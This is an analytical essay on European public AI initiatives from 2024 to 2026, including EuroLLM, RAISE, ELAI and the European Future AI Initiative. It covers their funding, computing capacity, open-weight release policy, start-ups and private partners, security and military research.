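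In February 2026 EuroLLM released a larger model, with 22 billion weights, along with its web training data and code. Its developers report in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) that the model performs about as well as others of similar size. Alexandra Birch, one of its developers, points out in the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B* that universities and smaller organisations can still run and study a model of this size.

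These projects show that public teams spread over many countries can train models together and publish nearly everything. MixtureVitae suggests that developers can use data they may legally share without giving up quality, at least at the sizes tested. Over the next few years it should become clear whether companies and public bodies use the models, which matters more to the public-return argument than the number of releases.

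They provide almost no evidence about whether releasing a frontier model is safe. If nobody misuses a model with two billion weights, that is probably because attackers can download far stronger ones. Its developers don't need to protect weights that they give away, so the project doesn't test a laboratory's security either. Governments also give up little by sharing the results of a €37 million project. CFG's laboratory would cost more than 800 times as much, and governments that had paid for it might well want to sell access or keep the best models for themselves.

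### Would Europe be paying for its competitors?

An obvious objection to releasing a model is that American and Chinese companies that paid nothing towards it could download it on the day it came out. They could then combine it with their own data and far larger computing centres, and sell the result back to Europeans.

Tarkowski and Sieker do not address this objection directly, but their brief suggests a reply. They use "sovereignty" to mean resilience, the ability to keep essential services running under stress. On that view, a foreign company's copy does little harm because it does not make a European hospital's copy less useful. They also see open models as a way to increase competition, because European companies can build on them without depending on a new dominant supplier. They propose that Europe share the cost by developing open models jointly with countries such as the UK, Norway,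 Canada, South Korea, Brazil and India, none of which could easily match American or Chinese spending by itself.

OpenEuroLLM offers some support for this reply, because it has gained from foreign releases. Its 38 models follow the design of Meta's Llama and use the tokenizer from Google's Gemma 3. One of its partners, Silo AI, belongs to the American chipmaker AMD. A European project that used other people's models while closing its own would be hard to defend and might encourage others to close theirs.

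The reply is convincing for a model that trails the leaders. Companies with better models would learn little from it, and those without can already download strong Chinese models. The reply would be less convincing if a European laboratory found a better way to build AI, as CFG hopes. Rivals with more chips could then scale up the method faster than Europe could. Withholding the weights would not prevent that if the laboratory had published the method, so in this case the objection applies to open science as much as to open models.

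Even a model that lags behind could earn more for foreign companies than for European ones. Three American companies hold more than 65% of Europe's cloud market, and European customers without their own computers might rent the free model from them. A licence that barred foreign companies would break the brief's rule that anyone may use and share the models, and would be difficult to enforce abroad. Tarkowski and Sieker's plan therefore needs public hosting as well as released weights, and they want Europe's planned AI computing centres to provide it so that customers have a European place to run the model.

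## What the Commission and governments have set up, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in science", which would help researchers in every field to use AI. That July Ursula von der Leyen promised something broader, a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does. Since then, the Commission has set up RAISE, a research network, and seven governments are founding a laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI).

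### RAISE: a network without a laboratory

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) included RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, alongside plans for very large computing centres called AI gigafactories. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) hoped RAISE would become the research arm of its proposed CERN for AI. In its *Response to the call for evidence*, submitted to the Commission, CFG asked for an independent body with the same two tracks as its blueprint: in-house teams at a central hub and research programmes across Europe.

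The submission also proposes that a pharmaceutical company could give a drug discovery programme its data on molecules and receive early access to the resulting models. Early access is easier to combine with openness than a share of the intellectual property, because the institution could still publish the models once the company's head start ended.

The Commission chose a much lighter design. On 3 November 2025 it presented the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) as a "virtual institute" in a pilot phase (European Commission, *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'*, 2025). The pilot receives €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which is less than a tenth of what CERN spends in a year. A further €600 million is for researchers' access to the gigafactories, which do not exist yet, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to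 Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. As of July 2026, the EU had invited bids for up to seven gigafactories at a total cost of €30 billion, of which only about €1 billion was committed (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, 2026).

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens of CAIRNE objected that the Commission's schemes bear little resemblance to CERN. That is hard to dispute for RAISE, which has no founding treaty, no common site and no funding guaranteed for decades. In a press release on the "RAISE trilemma", the Centre for Future Generations warned that without more focus the scheme could become "everything and nothing at once". In the Commission's defence, a pilot can start quickly and grow later. A network may also be enough to help biologists and climate scientists use AI, though it is a poor substitute for a laboratory when building leading models.

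ELLIS members supported RAISE, and their network has since benefited from it. In November 2026 the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), which grew partly out of ELLIS, won the Commission's competition to run a pilot virtual institute within RAISE. Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026) reports that ELAI has 33 partner institutions and 21 supporting ones in 17 countries, including Japan and Canada. The University of Copenhagen leads it, and work begins on 1 January 2027. Its research topics include the efficiency, safety and security of AI.

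ELAI will receive €17 million over five years. Divided equally, that is about €100,000 a year for each partner, roughly the cost of one researcher. In 2018 the founders of ELLIS thought that one of their laboratories might need up to €30 million a year. ELAI can organise joint research and exchange students, but it cannot train large models on this budget, so it will hardly ever have to decide whether to release dangerous weights.

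Its researchers will have to publish their papers, because Horizon Europe requires open access to the scientific articles it funds. For data, the programme asks that it be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The institutions that produce the results own them, so a university could meet its obligation to publish by describing a model in an article and still keep the weights private.

In October 2026, the Commission invited companies and charitable foundations to support RAISE with contributions in kind. Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind, Sanofi, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the publishers Elsevier and Frontiers made the first pledges, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributors can offer computing power, data, software licences, training or access to advanced models, and must show lasting support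 for science beyond their direct commercial interests.

These pledges could save laboratories a good deal of money. They also mean that a scheme that began with a promise to pool Europe's own resources now relies partly on American companies for its tools. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, and scientists who build their methods around a donated service may have to pay for it later.

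### EFAI: from announcement to launch

France, Germany and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025. They wanted it to be the world's best-funded non-profit of its kind and to develop more capable and more reliable models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, welcomed the plan in *Frontier AI initiative*, arguing that a non-profit could take on risky research that companies avoid and would be under less pressure to rush out products.

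The initiative also adds the part of CFG's design that RAISE left out. RAISE could coordinate researchers who already work at universities, while the new laboratory could do the work best kept in-house. CFG wanted a single organisation to do both, but Europe has in effect split the work between two.

By January 2026 the plan had the backing of 30 leading researchers, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi (2026), *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. The launch was due in late March but took place on 2 December. By then "Future" had replaced "Frontier" in the lab's name. The founding countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, and the Commission supports them. The lab is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector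 on AI frontier research lab*.

The French presidency published the terms in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). EFAI will take on research that pays off too slowly for venture capital and needs more computing and engineering than a university can provide. The founders want to go "beyond large language models", the technology behind ChatGPT. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists some early priorities: systems that learn by trial and error, agents that carry out tasks on their own, AI for robots and other machines, and "world models", which predict how an environment will change.

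This resembles CFG's original plan to look for methods that companies had neglected, but many companies already work on agents and robots.

EFAI's founders plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form for digital projects that several member states run together. The Commission has promised to speed up its approval. An EDIC does not need a treaty ratified by every national parliament, so in this respect the founders have followed CFG's advice more closely than CAIRNE's. It is faster to set up than a treaty-based body but somewhat less permanent, and the commitments announced so far run for only five years.

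### What the money and chips can do

EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The private partners have together committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. CFG's laboratory would have spent at least €10 billion a year.

The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, also for five years. This would give EFAI the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running day and night. That is about a ninth of the roughly 100,000 chips the Commission wants in each gigafactory, and about 6% of the 200,000 processors in CFG's first plan.

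How large a model EFAI could train with these hours depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, can do around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job. At that rate, 100 million hours would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 14 times Tarkowski and Sieker's threshold for a large model. EFAI could therefore train a much larger model than OpenEuroLLM's, even if experiments took up most of the hours.

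EFAI would also need enough chips in one place. To use half of its yearly allowance in a single three-month training run, it would need about 23,000 connected chips, while other scientists waited for the same machines. The governments have so far promised computing hours, which are less useful for such a run than a large machine of EFAI's own.

The Centre for Future Generations, citing estimates by Epoch AI, expected that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train frontier models. By that standard, a conventional model from EFAI is unlikely to match those of the leading companies. It would probably also trail the best open-weight models, so publishing it would add little danger. Deciding whether to publish would be harder if one of EFAI's less conventional projects succeeded.

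Germany is also funding companies directly through Next Frontier AI, a €125 million programme. The innovation agency SPRIND runs the programme and hopes to create three frontier laboratories in Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026).

### What "based on open science" commits EFAI to

The Élysée called EFAI an "open" laboratory and promised breakthroughs "based on open science". That commits its researchers to publishing their results and methods, but not necessarily the weights, training data or code.

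Suppose an EFAI team builds a world model that lets robots handle unfamiliar objects. The team could publish a detailed paper and put the weights and code online for any factory in the world to use. It could also publish the same paper but license the weights exclusively to a start-up founded by two of its members. Both would be open science in the broad sense, but in the second case the public would get the paper without the weights.

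EFAI's non-profit status doesn't determine whether its models will be open either, since a non-profit may sell licences or charge for access as long as it doesn't distribute the profits to owners. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. By 2020 it was selling access to its GPT-3 model and keeping the weights private. It had found that large models were expensive to build and could be misused, and a European laboratory will face the same problems.

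A public funder can set licence terms before anyone has trained a model. The Commission did so in its Large AI Grand Challenge, whose winners could release their models for non-commercial use only. The call for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge of February 2026 also set a licence requirement, and the Commission chose a winning consortium in June. Such a condition is simple to apply to one planned model, but EFAI will run many projects whose results nobody can foresee. It therefore needs a general rule with a procedure for exceptions. Its statutes would be a natural place for the principle, and an internal policy for the details, which will need frequent revision.

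### Start-ups and private partners

EFAI's founders also want it to produce new European technology companies. In their 2025 announcement, they planned to hand projects over once "private capital can take over". Investors usually want a start-up to own something competitors cannot copy, and a start-up from EFAI may not have anything like that if EFAI had published everything.

Patents offer a partial answer. In Europe an inventor must apply for a patent before publishing the invention, so a laboratory can file first and publish soon afterwards. Everyone may then read about the method, but companies need permission to use it. However, European patent law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", which makes many advances in AI difficult to patent. A start-up's main advantage is then more likely to be its weights, its data and its staff's experience. If EFAI releases the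 weights, the start-up has to compete on service and on how quickly it improves the model. Many software companies do well this way, but some investors would be deterred.

The private partners could gain from free models, since AMD sells chips and Schwarz Digits sells cloud services that customers could use to run them. They therefore have less reason to oppose open release than a company that sells access to its own models. But they might still ask to see results early, or want EFAI to design its models for their products.

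The companies' contribution gives them influence, particularly if their €800 million is part of the initial €1 billion, because most of the money for salaries would then be private. But at an illustrative price of €2 per GPU hour, the promised public computing time would be worth €200 million a year, more than the partners' €160 million, so the governments are in a good position to insist on terms that protect the public's share. The ELLIS letter of 2018 suggested a modest term, that research done jointly with industry must be openly publishable. A limit on how long partners may use a result before everyone else would be just as useful.

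### Security in an open laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations advised EFAI's founders to prepare security for "geopolitically sensitive research" before the launch. It expected research on reliable AI to be valuable and so to attract spies and thieves. It also thought the laboratory was the right place for work with both civilian and military uses. The same article recommended teams of mixed nationality, as at CERN, and partners from Canada, Switzerland and the UK. One institution could do all of this, but each additional partner makes the sensitive research harder to keep secret.

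CFG's advice fits awkwardly with a laboratory based on open science, and CFG could have chosen a better example. If EFAI discovered how to make AI systems more reliable, Europe would gain from American and Chinese companies adopting the method, since Europeans use their models too. Keeping it secret might help European industry for a while, but it would leave everyone else's systems less safe. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a model that can break into computer networks, or for a cheaper way to train one.

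To keep a cheaper training method from rivals, EFAI would have to delay or withhold the paper as well as the weights. Most researchers accept delays in publishing unpatched software flaws. They would find it harder to accept a permanent ban on publishing their main result, and some scientists EFAI hopes to attract might not join a laboratory that could impose one.

EFAI also has to decide whether to accept military work, which CERN's convention forbids. Its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Sankowski heads IDEAS, a Polish research institute that belongs to ELAI and, according to Nauka w Polsce, answers to the ministers for digital affairs and national defence. His membership shows how closely civilian and defence research on AI already overlap in some of the founding countries, though it does not make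 EFAI a military project. A ban like CERN's would be clear and reassure many academics. Without one, EFAI would need separate teams and buildings for defence projects, because it could hardly run them under the same publication rules as the rest of its research.
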